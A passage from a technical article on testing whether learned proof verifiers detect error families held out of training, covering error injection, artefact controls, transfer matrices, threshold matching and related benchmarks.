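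For these errors, Chi and Wang check whether any step in the chain uses a rule in the wrong direction, relies on a fact that no earlier step has established, or belongs to a loop. An evaluator could check ordinary proofs in a similar way by listing which earlier results each step uses and looking for a cycle. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite proofs as modules with explicit premises and conclusions, and require the links between modules to contain no cycles.

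Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors and may not cover those in open-ended reasoning. Three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one" make up 54% of their 20,000 training examples, while circular references make up 4.7%. Another 5.9% repeat an established step, and an evaluator testing proof verifiers should leave these out because repetition doesn't invalidate a proof. The templates also supply every rule a chain needs, so they can't test a verifier's recall of the conditions of a theorem from outside the problem.

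### One proof with four different errors

The same approach works for ordinary mathematics, although a person usually has to do the prover's job. Take the problem of finding the largest whole number that divides *N* = *n*²(*n*² − 1) for every whole number *n*. A correct solution is:

1. When *n* = 2, *N* = 4 × 3 = 12, so the answer is at most 12.
2. *N* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × *n* × (*n* + 1), and one of *n* − 1, *n* and *n* + 1 is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides *N*.
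3. If *n* is even, 4 divides *n*². If *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even. Either way, 4 divides *N*.
4. If two numbers with no common factor both divide *N*, so does their product. So 3 × 4 = 12 divides *N*, and the answer is 12.

The evaluator can turn it into four flawed versions, leaving line 2 alone each time.

| Family | Line with the error | Other lines that change |
|---|---|---|
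| Calculation slip | Line 1: When *n* = 2, *N* = 2 × 3 = 6, so the answer is at most 6. | Line 3: One of *n* − 1 and *n* is even, so 2 divides *N*. Line 4 ends: So 3 × 2 = 6 divides *N*, and the answer is 6. |
| Unjustified step | Line 3: Clearly, 4 divides *N*. | None |
| Circular argument | Line 3: 12 always divides *N*, so 4 does too. | None |
| Misapplied lemma | Line 4 ends: So 2 × 6 = 12 divides *N*, and the answer is 12. | Line 3: One of *n* − 1 and *n* is even, so 2 divides *N*. Since 3 also divides *N*, so does 6. |

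The calculation slip drops a square in line 1. If lines 3 and 4 were unchanged, the proof would contain two contradictory claims, that the answer is at most 6 and that it is 12. The new lines remove the contradiction, so a verifier has to recompute line 1 or find another way to show that the answer is wrong.

In the circular version, line 3 assumes what line 4 is supposed to prove. In the misapplied-lemma version, the lemma requires two numbers with no common factor, but 2 and 6 are both even. Every other statement in that version is true, including the answer. The unjustified step is also true, but in a solution this short the missing argument is a large part of the proof, so the gap would be fatal under a strict standard.

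Only the calculation slip leads to a wrong answer. A verifier that solved the problem itself and compared answers would catch that version and accept the other three. The evaluator should therefore report detection rates separately for flawed proofs with right conclusions and those with wrong ones, or choose errors so that wrong conclusions are about equally common in each family.

### Where to find natural errors

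*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides annotated mistakes in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked long solutions and recorded where or why the flawed ones failed, so researchers can test whether a verifier finds the actual error as well as whether it rejects the solution.

The medical set has the clearest natural errors. A version of GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions, chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong, and two clinicians assessed each answer. Models also wrote the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments, but the errors in these are less clearly natural. The researchers asked for arguments on both sides of each question, so half of them defend the wrong answer on instruction.

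The mathematics set in *FindTheFlaws* contains injected errors. Recchia and colleagues started with 187 expert solutions, asked GPT-4 to corrupt them and reviewed the results by hand. Only 95 questions remained after they removed faulty source material, solutions with too little detail and cases without a reasonable error. The science set contains deliberately deceptive explanations, which experts often rewrote to make them more convincing. The dataset is a useful model for recording errors, but it lacks the natural mathematical errors needed to test proof verifiers.

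Research papers do contain such errors. Barkallah and colleagues looked at mathematics papers posted between 2023 and 2025 on arXiv, a public archive where authors can upload revised versions with a comment. They searched the comments for corrections to a lemma, theorem or proposition, filtered the results with a small language model and then checked them by hand. The final dataset has 100 papers with 109 known errors. A verifier receives the flawed version and has to locate the error.

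The dataset is difficult. Even after eight runs, both methods that Barkallah and colleagues tested missed about 40% of the known errors. But it has two limitations for a held-out test:

- It records where an error is but not what kind of error it is. One comment mentions "a mistake in the calculations", which suggests a family, while another mentions only minor corrections. For many papers, someone would have to read the proof, and probably the corrected version as well, to assign a family.
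- The authors may not have noticed or mentioned every error. If a verifier objects to another lemma, it could be right, so the dataset gives only an upper limit on false alarms.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) collected 1,225 withdrawn arXiv papers whose retraction comments specify the error. The dataset excludes errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as bugs in code or unreliable raw data. When *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automated reviewers on these papers, some reviews got no credit for identifying a real problem because it didn't match the retraction comment.

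Referee reports give more detail. Barkallah and colleagues also used reports on AI-written proofs from the second round of First Proof. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. Each error comes with a passage from the proof and a description of what is wrong, so an evaluator could sort the errors into families. However, 24 errors are far too few to train a verifier or to estimate the detection rate for each family precisely.

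### How an injected error can give itself away

Injected errors can share superficial features that let a verifier catch a new family without checking validity. The four versions above have this problem. The correct line 3 contains three sentences, but the unjustified and circular versions replace them with one short sentence. A verifier trained on unjustified steps might learn to reject proofs with an unusually short line. It would then catch the circular version without detecting the circularity. Chi and Wang's baker example has a similar problem, since the correct chain has seven steps and the flawed one has six.

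Reward models are known to respond to such features. *DynaCF* (2026) lists several that earlier research identified, including length, formatting, verbosity, signs of confidence and stock phrases. Using a language model to inject errors can add more of these features. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced an implausible error.

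A detectable artefact doesn't necessarily affect what a model learns, though. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined training data that paired real text with wrong alternatives written by a model. Surface features could help tell the two apart, largely because the wrong alternatives for code were near-copies with an injected bug. Yet reinforcement learning on this data did not measurably increase the model's reliance on shortcuts compared with training on a matched control set without the artefact. The model was trained to do tasks rather than verify proofs, and larger training runs might give a different result. Still, the finding suggests that evaluators should measure both whether an artefact exists and whether the verifier uses it.

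### Controls for editing artefacts

The most direct control is to have the person or model that injects the errors also rewrite lines in valid proofs without making them wrong. For example, line 3 could become "Every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so 4 divides *n*² or *n*² − 1, and therefore *N*." These harmless edits should match the harmful ones in number, position and effect on length. Someone also has to check that the edited proofs are still valid.

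Some valid proofs with harmless edits should go into the training set, labelled as valid, so that signs of editing no longer predict the label. Others should go into the test set. Suppose a verifier rejects 85% of flawed proofs from the held-out family, 10% of untouched valid proofs and 70% of valid proofs with harmless edits. Its balanced F1 is about 0.87 if the valid proofs are untouched and 0.44 if they are edited, which is worse than random guessing. Most of its apparent success would come from recognising edits.

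A second control is to use a different generator for the held-out family. If one model injected all the errors in the seen families, another model or a person can write the held-out ones, so a verifier can't rely on patterns in the first model's errors. But the second generator's errors may be easier or harder to find, so it is better to have both generators produce errors in the held-out family and score the two sets separately. The base verifier's results on each set roughly indicate how hard those errors are to find. If training improves detection only for errors from the familiar generator, the verifier has probably learned something about that generator.

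The evaluator can also train a simple classifier to separate flawed proofs from valid ones in the seen families using only surface features, such as the number of lines, line length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. The evaluator then tests it on the held-out family. With equal numbers of flawed and valid proofs, guessing would give 50% accuracy. If the classifier reaches 70%, a verifier could do as well without following the mathematics, so the evaluator should revise the data before training the verifier.

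This control can miss subtler cues that a large verifier might find. It can also flag features that are part of the error. For example, an unjustified step is often short because it leaves out an argument. Adding valid proofs with short, routine steps helps with this second problem, because a verifier then has to judge whether the missing detail matters.

The last control is a test on natural errors from the held-out family. Nobody edited these proofs to make them wrong, so the verifier can't rely on signs of injection. The evaluator should also run the base verifier and the full-training verifier, which has trained on every family, on the same proofs. If even the full-training verifier does badly, injected errors may be poor training for natural ones, and the test provides little evidence about transfer between families. If it does well but the verifier trained without the family does no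 better than the base verifier, the lack of training on that family is a more likely explanation for the failure.

There may be too few natural examples to make this comparison precise, especially for misapplied lemmas. If a verifier detects 12 of 20 natural examples, its detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

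## Splitting the data and training the comparison verifiers

Once the proofs are labelled by family, the evaluator trains one verifier for each family on data that excludes it, and several more for comparison. If a verifier rejects 60% of misapplied lemmas without having trained on any, the comparison verifiers are needed to tell whether it learned to do this from other errors or the starting model could already do it.

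### The hold-out procedure

For *K* families, the procedure is:

1. Split the problems, not the proofs, into training, validation and test sets. Every proof of a given problem, valid or flawed, goes into the same set.
2. Fix the starting model, the prompt and the training settings. If the settings need tuning, write down a rule for choosing them that uses only the seen families.
3. Pick a family *k*. Delete every proof with *k* as its main or second label from the training and validation sets. Delete any example or description of *k* from the prompt.
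4. Train the starting model on the remaining proofs.
5. Use the validation set to choose which saved version of the model to keep and, if the verifier gives scores, the threshold for rejection.
6. Test the verifier on flawed proofs whose only label is *k* and on valid proofs, including some with harmless edits. All of them come from the test problems.
7. Go back to the starting model and repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other families.
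8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data and other chance elements of training.

Step 7 has to start from the original model because a verifier can't unlearn a family it has already trained on. The valid proofs in step 6 reveal when a verifier detects more errors only because it rejects more proofs overall.

### What each comparison rules out

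Suppose the training set has 4,000 valid proofs and 1,000 flawed proofs from each of four families, and the evaluator holds out misapplied lemmas.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs in training | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 1,000 from each of three families | Detection without examples of the family |
| Base | None | Whether the ability was there before verifier training |
| Full-training | 1,000 from each of four families | Whether the model can learn this family from these data |
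| Random-removal | 750 from each of four families | Whether a smaller training set explains a lower score |
| Single-family | 1,000 from one family | Which families help with which others |

The base verifier must have the same weights and prompt as the model that the evaluator then trains. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a related comparison between a trained PRM and a prompted language model on *ProcessBench*. On flawed solutions, the PRM's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and 13 points higher for those from OlympiadBench. These gains are averages over all kinds of error, so they can't show whether training helped with kinds missing from the training data.

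The full-training verifier shows how much training improves detection when no error family is held out. If the base verifier detects 40% of misapplied lemmas and the full-training verifier detects 45%, training barely helped even though it included examples of that error. A held-out verifier that detects 41% would then be very weak evidence about transfer.

Holding out a family also shrinks the training set, which could by itself lower detection. The random-removal verifier is trained with the same number of flawed proofs removed, but they are drawn at random from all the families. If the verifier trained on all the data detects 80% of misapplied lemmas, the random-removal verifier 62% and the held-out verifier 60%, the smaller training set could account for nearly all of the drop. The data ablation for ProofVerifier, a learned proof verifier, is harder to interpret because it compares training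 sets of different sizes.

The evaluator should remove only flawed proofs for this control. Both the held-out and random-removal training sets then contain 4,000 valid proofs and 3,000 flawed ones, so the share of valid proofs rises from 50% to 57% in each. This shift might make a verifier more lenient, but it affects both verifiers equally.

Error families of different sizes need separate controls. Chi and Wang reduced the most frequent errors to make their training set more balanced, but confusions between logical connectives still far outnumber circular references, so one random-removal run could not serve as the control for both.

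The held-out verifier can also do worse than the base verifier. If most of the flawed proofs in training contain arithmetic slips, the model may learn to treat correct arithmetic as a sign that a proof is valid and stop checking whether the conditions of lemmas hold. Without the base verifier's score, the evaluator would see a low detection rate but not know that training had caused it.

### The transfer matrix

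The single-family runs fill a *K* by *K* table. Each row is the family in training and each column is the family in the test. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is

*G*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢⱼ − *B*ⱼ

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the detection rate on family *j* after training on family *i* alone, and *B*ⱼ is the base verifier's rate on family *j*. To keep the classes balanced, each run in this example would use 1,000 valid proofs alongside its 1,000 flawed ones. With invented figures, in percentage points, the result might be:

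| Trained on | Calculation slips | Unjustified steps | Circular arguments | Misapplied lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | +40 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Unjustified steps | +4 | +35 | +12 | +20 |
| Circular arguments | 0 | +10 | +45 | +3 |
| Misapplied lemmas | +3 | +18 | +2 | +38 |

The diagonal entries show what the model learns about a family from its own examples, and the other entries show transfer between families. Here, training on unjustified steps improves detection of misapplied lemmas and vice versa, while training on calculation slips improves detection of almost no other family. If the evaluator then held out misapplied lemmas and the verifier still detected them well, the unjustified steps in training would be the likely reason. It would be worth checking whether the two families are separate or whether the labellers had confused them.

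A row can also have high values throughout because the verifier has become stricter. For example, training on unjustified steps might teach it to reject any proof with a short line, so the evaluator should report the false-rejection rate beside each row.

The held-out runs are still needed alongside the matrix, because a verifier trained on three families together may learn something it wouldn't learn from any one of them. A verifier trained only on calculation slips can succeed by comparing digits. To succeed on slips, gaps and circular arguments at once, it needs either three separate cues or a more general check, and the general check may be easier to learn. Combining families can also hurt, if training on one undoes some of what the verifier learned from another.

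### How the held-out family leaks into training

A problem that appears in both training and test can leak information between error families. An evaluator who injects errors may have four flawed versions of the same proof, such as the one about the largest number that always divides *n*²(*n*² − 1). If the valid proof and its circular version are in training and the misapplied-lemma version is in the test, the verifier might flag the test proof only because a line differs from the valid proof it was trained on. Splitting by problem prevents this, as long as reworded problems and those with only the numbers changed stay with the originals.

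Training data can also leak the held-out family through proofs that contain a second error from it, and step 3 prevents this only if labellers record every error. In *MiRL* (2026), which concerns the mistakes of AI agents issuing computer commands, the labelling prompt tells labellers to record every error type that fits. It also lists exclusions for each type and names the similar type a labeller might confuse it with. The same approach would suit proofs. If recording every error removes 1,300 proofs from training instead of 1,000, the random-removal control should lose 1,300 as well.

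Instructions can leak the held-out error family even without examples. A grading rubric that includes the line "check that the conditions of every theorem hold" describes how to catch misapplied lemmas. If the base verifier gets the same rubric, the comparison is still fair, but it measures whether training helps a model follow that instruction. A neutral prompt, such as a request to decide whether the proof is valid and explain why, is closer to the original question.

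The source of the labels can also undermine the test. If a stronger model that already detects misapplied lemmas labels the training proofs, it may reject a supposedly valid proof because of a misapplied lemma that nobody had noticed. The held-out error then enters training with the correct label. If a generative verifier also trains on the stronger model's written analyses, even the analysis of a valid proof can demonstrate the missing skill, which is checking that a lemma's conditions hold. For example, the analysis might include the sentence "Rolle's theorem applies here because the function is differentiable."

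Taking labels from the record of injected errors avoids the first problem. To address the second, the evaluator can have the starting model write its own analyses and keep those that reach the right verdict. Some of these analyses will still check the conditions of theorems, since that is part of judging a valid proof, but this shows an ability the starting model already had.

### Pretraining and what the test can measure

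No split can remove what the starting model learned in pretraining. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that using a pretrained model brings in its whole pretraining dataset. A language model's pretraining data probably includes textbook warnings about circular arguments and corrections to faulty proofs. Filtering these out and pretraining again would be very expensive and would also remove much of the mathematics the verifier needs.

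Research on image classifiers shows how much pretraining can affect a test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with a network trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They then trained it on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, and tested it on a style left out of training. Average accuracy was 67.9% when they updated only the last layer and 65.5% when they updated the whole network. More learning from the training styles did not help, so most of the success on the new style probably came from pretraining.

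With a network pretrained on images without labels, the result reversed, at 43.4% for the last layer and 57.3% for the whole network. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. This recommendation is little help for language models, which already train without separate labels, because their training text can itself contain labels. For example, a textbook may include a faulty proof, followed by a sentence explaining that it is circular.

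The test therefore measures how much verifier training improves or weakens an ability the base model may already have. It can't show whether a model could recognise a kind of error it had never encountered anywhere.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) sorted test images by how well the pretrained model matched each image to its correct label before any further training. After the model was trained on other domains, its accuracy was close to perfect for the best-matched images and could be almost zero for the worst-matched. Every method they tested performed poorly on images that the pretrained model had not learned well.

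An evaluator could run the base verifier ten times on each held-out proof and separate the proofs whose errors it usually catches from those whose errors it usually misses. A gain on the usually missed proofs would be better evidence of a new ability than a gain on proofs the base verifier already judged correctly six times out of ten. The evaluator needs fresh runs of the base verifier for the final comparison, because some proofs will land in the missed group by chance and the base verifier will tend to do better on them when rerun.

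### Earlier leave-one-out tests

Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, credits the original leave-one-out method to Lachenbruch and Mickey in 1968. The method removes one example from the training data, rebuilds the classifier and checks whether it classifies that example correctly, then repeats this for every other example. The resulting error rate is more realistic than one measured on the training data. But similar examples remain in the training data each time, so the method estimates performance on the kinds of examples used in training.

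Later tests left out whole groups. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several sources of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on another, such as sketches. Researchers in network intrusion and face-spoofing detection use leave-one-attack-out tests, which are closer to the test for verifiers. For example, they might train a face-spoofing detector on printed photographs and replayed videos, then test it on masks, which were not in the training data.

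### Choosing settings without the held-out family

Domain generalization also showed how easily the held-out group can influence a result through the choice of settings, such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a shared test of nine training methods on seven image datasets. They compared three ways of choosing settings:

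- accuracy on validation examples pooled from the training domains
- accuracy on each training domain in turn, after training on the others
- accuracy on validation examples from the test domain itself.

Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% respectively. Most of the drop to 63.8% came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured digits where the relationship between image and label changes between domains. Without it, the first two averages would be about 69.5% and 68.7%.

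Choosing settings on the test domain could also change which method scored higher. Invariant risk minimization, a method meant to find features that work in every domain, scored 69.2% against 68.9% for ordinary training when settings were chosen this way. With pooled validation, it scored 66.0% against 67.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider selection on the test domain a valid way to benchmark methods, so they report it as a separate "oracle" result and allow each method only 20 evaluations on that domain.

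The equivalent mistake for verifiers would be to use proofs with misapplied lemmas to choose the learning rate or the rejection threshold when that error family is held out. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) made this kind of mistake openly when it chose its models using data from the test domain, which it compared to consulting an oracle.

Yu and colleagues found that the advantage from looking at the test domain shrank by 35% to 79% when one choice of settings had to serve three test domains instead of one. Using the same settings for every held-out family would similarly leave less room for tuning. But the evaluator has to fix those settings beforehand on other data, because each family is a seen family in *K* − 1 of the runs and could influence the settings used in its own test.

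One argument for choosing settings by holding out one of the seen families is that this resembles the final test. Another is that pooled validation can hide uneven performance. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of a rule with no errors in half the domains and a 50% error rate in the others. Its average error is 25%, so on average it would beat a rule with a 30% error rate everywhere, despite doing far worse in half the domains.

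The more elaborate selection has not reliably helped in practice. Zaveri developed a selection rule on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others (*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, 2026). The rule took the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picked the one with the highest and most even accuracy when each training domain was left out in turn. Across 14 new test domains, accuracy was 0.097 percentage points higher than with pooled validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule gave higher accuracy in five domains and lower accuracy in nine.

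That interval is too wide to show that the two approaches are equivalent, and nobody seems to have compared them for verifiers. Still, pooled validation is a sensible default because it requires training fewer models. In an earlier experiment, Zaveri had to train three models instead of one to score each candidate setting by leaving domains out.

### What a generalization bound can promise

A bound from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), relates a model's errors on familiar and unfamiliar data. Let *S* be a mixture of valid proofs and flawed proofs from the seen families, and *T* the same mixture with flawed proofs from the held-out family instead. Let *H* be the set of verifiers that training could produce. With sampling error left out, every verifier *h* in *H* satisfies

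ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

Here ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the verifier's error rates on the two mixtures. The term ½*d*(*S*, *T*) measures how much the mixtures differ. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of verifiers in *H*, between how often the two disagree on *S* and how often they disagree on *T*. The term λ is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that a single verifier in *H* can achieve.

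Let *h*\* be the verifier that achieves λ. On *T*, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on *T* is at most their disagreement on *S* plus ½*d*(*S*, *T*), and they can disagree on *S* only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

In a simple example with two verifiers, A classifies every proof correctly, and B does the same except that it accepts every misapplied lemma. Half the proofs in each mixture are valid. Every invalid proof in *T* misapplies a lemma, and none in *S* does. The verifiers therefore agree on all of *S* but disagree on half of *T*, so ½*d*(*S*, *T*) is 0.5. Since A makes no errors, λ is 0.

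Verifier B makes no errors on the seen families, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 50% on *T*. B's error rate on *T* is exactly 50%, no better than that of a verifier that accepts every proof. More data from the seen families can't help, because A and B give the same answer on all of it.

The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that training will produce B. The outcome depends on what the base model already knows and which rule is easier to learn, so it has to be tested by experiment.

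### Whether newer theory for verifiers helps

In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) propose a similar bound for PRMs trained on labels from formal verification tools, which check logic and proofs mechanically. They measure the difference between training and test data by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. Misapplied lemmas make up none of *S* and half of *T*, so the distance is again at least 0.5. The bound adds this distance in full, so it also can't rule out verifier B.

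The paper's results also provide little support. One row of a table lists an error of 0.082 and a transfer accuracy of 78.6%, and these figures are inconsistent if they describe the same predictions. In the same table, the bound rises by 0.084 as the distance rises by 0.25, but the theorem implies a rise of at least 0.25 if its other terms stay the same.

Earlier theory, in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assumed that training and test examples come from the same fixed distribution, which holding out a family deliberately violates. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any sequence of problems and solutions. After each verdict, the learner finds out where the first faulty step was. If the class of possible verifiers includes a correct one and is not too complex, the learner is guaranteed to make only a bounded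 number of mistakes.

A learner choosing between only A and B might start with B and accept one misapplied lemma. The feedback would rule out B, and the learner would make no more mistakes. A held-out test gives no such feedback, so B would accept all 200 misapplied lemmas. The guarantee is about how quickly a verifier can learn a new family, not whether it detects the family beforehand.

The theory does suggest one way to catch unseen errors. If the learner must never accept a faulty step, it can accept a step only when every verifier still consistent with the evidence would accept it. After training on the seen families, both A and B remain possible, so the learner would reject misapplied lemmas because A does. But a realistic class would contain many other verifiers, some of which reject valid steps, and the learner would have to reject those steps too. Balcan and colleagues show that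 allowing one more wrongly accepted step can sometimes avoid an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. Ordinary verifier training also produces a single model, without a list of the alternatives that fit the data equally well.

### How many training runs the test needs

For four families and three seeds, the full design requires 39 training runs:

| Verifier | Runs |
|---|---|
| Base | 0 |
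| Held-out | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Full-training | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Random-removal, matched to each family | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Single-family | 4 × 3 = 12 |

Tuning by trying 20 settings for each run, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, would bring the total to 780 training runs. They trained 45,900 networks, but these were image classifiers, which take much less compute to train than a large language model. Most evaluators will need to fix the settings in advance.

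If compute is short, the evaluator can first make the families the same size, so that one random-removal verifier per seed works for all four. This cuts the total from 39 runs to 30. Dropping the single-family runs as well cuts it to 18. That removes the transfer matrix, which helps explain a result, but keeps every comparison needed to establish one. Holding out only two families, perhaps circular arguments and misapplied lemmas, reduces the total to 12, but the conclusion then covers only those two.

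The evaluator should keep the full-training verifier, since it takes only three runs and a low held-out score is hard to interpret without it. The evaluator should also use more than one seed, because a single seed can't distinguish a difference between families from random variation between runs. More seeds don't make up for having few families, though. Twelve held-out runs still test transfer to only four kinds of error, all chosen by the evaluator.

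## Scoring the held-out family, with a worked example

The evaluator has to compare verifiers' detection rates at the same false-rejection rate. Otherwise, a verifier that rejects 40% of all proofs at random could seem to have learned to detect an error it had never seen. It would reject about 40% of the flawed proofs in any held-out family, more than a base verifier that rejected 25% of them, but it would also reject about 40% of valid proofs. At a false-rejection rate of 10%, random rejection catches about 10% of the flawed proofs in every family.

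### Matching the false-rejection rate

Some verifiers give each proof a score, with higher scores meaning that an error is more likely. If the validation set contains 1,000 valid proofs, the evaluator puts the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores, so the verifier rejects exactly 10% of those proofs. Each verifier needs its own threshold because training can shift the whole range of scores.

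The false-positive rate on new proofs won't be exactly 10%. With 1,000 validation proofs, it will probably fall between 8% and 12%, but with 100 it could range from about 5% to 17%. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in writing, has two rules that are useful here. It sets a threshold only if the calibration data is expected to produce at least 25 false positives. For a 10% target, that takes at least 250 valid proofs. The paper also reports the actual false-positive rate on every test set instead of assuming the target holds.

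The test also depends on the "valid" proofs being labelled correctly. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed olympiad proofs that human graders had marked as correct but models had rejected. In 20 such rejections, GPT-5 found a critical error that the graders had missed in nine cases and a minor error in another nine, and the other two rejections were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. If half of a strong verifier's "false" rejections are correct, a 10% limit on false rejections is really a 5% limit for that verifier. Someone should therefore check every proof labelled valid that any verifier rejects, remove the mislabelled ones for all verifiers and set the thresholds again.

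Proofs with small flaws cause a similar problem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counted only proofs scoring 7 out of 7 as correct, then repeated the analysis with 6-point proofs included. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on valid and flawed proofs, changed for most models. This is another reason to leave proofs with only recoverable errors out of the main test.

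### Verifiers that give only a verdict

A generative verifier usually ends its analysis with "valid" or "invalid", so there is no score to threshold. The evaluator can run it several times on each proof and use the share of rejections as the score. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using the model gpt-oss-120b on solutions to Putnam competition problems. Single verdicts could not keep false rejections below 5% without accepting everything, so their detection rate at that limit was zero. Voting across repeated runs detected 38.4% of flawed solutions at the same limit. More votes eventually stopped helping, because they make a proof's score more precise but don't improve the model's judgement.

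Eight runs allow only a few thresholds. Suppose a verifier rejects 13% of valid proofs when rejection requires at least three votes, and 7% when it requires at least four. To estimate the detection rate when 10% of valid proofs are rejected, the evaluator can average the detection rates at the two thresholds, which is equivalent to choosing between them with equal probability for each proof.

The voting rule and number of runs must be the same for every verifier. Pessimistic verification rejects a proof if any run rejects it. If a verifier wrongly rejects a valid proof in 2% of independent runs, eight runs will reject about 15% of valid proofs. Comparing a base verifier run once with a trained verifier run eight times would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of voting. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes fixing the prompts,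 settings and voting rule before anyone looks at the human labels, which is a good safeguard.

Another option is to describe the strictness in words. Barkallah and colleagues give a separate model a list of possible errors and a description of how strict to be, and it decides the verdict. This is convenient, but it can't target a 10% false-rejection rate precisely, and the description might mention the held-out family.

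If there is only one verdict per proof, signal detection theory offers a rough correction. It treats a rejection as evidence of an error exceeding a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *H* is the detection rate, *FA* is the false-rejection rate, and *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The value *d*′ measures how well the verifier separates flawed proofs from valid ones. The threshold is *c*, and a lower value means a stricter verifier.

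In one training run, Kong and colleagues rewarded a verifier for correct verdicts. Its detection rate rose from 51.6% to 67.3%, but its false-rejection rate also rose, from 23.9% to 34.5%, so *d*′ increased only from 0.75 to 0.85. At the original false-rejection rate, the formula implies that the trained verifier would detect about 55% of flawed proofs. That is a gain of about 4 points instead of 16, and even the smaller gain is uncertain because the test set has only 94 proofs.

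The formula assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for valid and flawed proofs. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes how to avoid this assumption by collecting confidence ratings and treating each level as a separate threshold. The evaluator can then plot the detection rate against the false rejection rate and compare the areas under the curves.

### Strictness can change without better judgement

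In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a verifier stricter without changing its weights. They recorded the model's internal activations at paragraph breaks in its written analyses, then computed the average difference between cases where it caught an error and cases where it accepted one. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen3-8B cut the number of flawed solutions it accepted by up to a third on one set of problems. A similar adjustment towards leniency reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%. Applying either adjustment to every solution improved accuracy on one kind of solution, flawed or correct, but reduced it on the other.

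In one example, the adjusted verifier also explained the error correctly, noting that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69. Training on other error families could similarly lead a verifier to use an ability it already had. The improvement would still be useful, but weak evidence that the verifier had learned a general way to check validity.

An earlier exchange in the same conversation can also change how strictly a model judges. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models judge solutions after an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The false-rejection rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. Compared with a fresh conversation, the threshold moved towards leniency in all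 15 combinations, but *d*′ did not detectably improve in any. The evaluator should therefore start a new conversation for each proof.

Scores that combine both kinds of accuracy only partly solve the problem. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of AI agents, uses a version of balanced accuracy that gives zero to a verifier that always accepts, always rejects or guesses, so random rejection earns no credit. But in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations even though the clearest change was in the threshold. Balanced F1 can also rise because of a threshold change, so it can't replace a comparison at a fixed false-rejection rate.

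### The transfer ratio

Error families differ in how much there is to gain from training on them. The transfer ratio accounts for this by dividing the gain without examples of the family by the gain with them:

transfer ratio = (held-out − base) / (full-training − base)

Each term is a detection rate on the same family at the same false-rejection rate. A ratio of 1 means training on the other families helped as much as training on all of them. A ratio of 0 means training on the other families didn't help, and a negative ratio usually means it made detection worse.

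The ratio is unstable when the full-training verifier barely improves on the base verifier. Suppose the full-training verifier detects 45% of flawed proofs, the base verifier 40%, and the held-out verifier 43%, which gives a ratio of 0.6. If there are 200 flawed proofs and the held-out verifier catches four more, the ratio rises to 1.0.

The ratio can also be misleading when training makes detection worse. If the base verifier detects 40% of errors, the held-out verifier 34% and the full-training verifier 37%, the ratio is (−6)/(−3) = 2, which looks like excellent transfer. The evaluator should always report the three detection rates, and leave out the ratio unless the full-training gain is clearly above zero.

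### A worked example with invented figures

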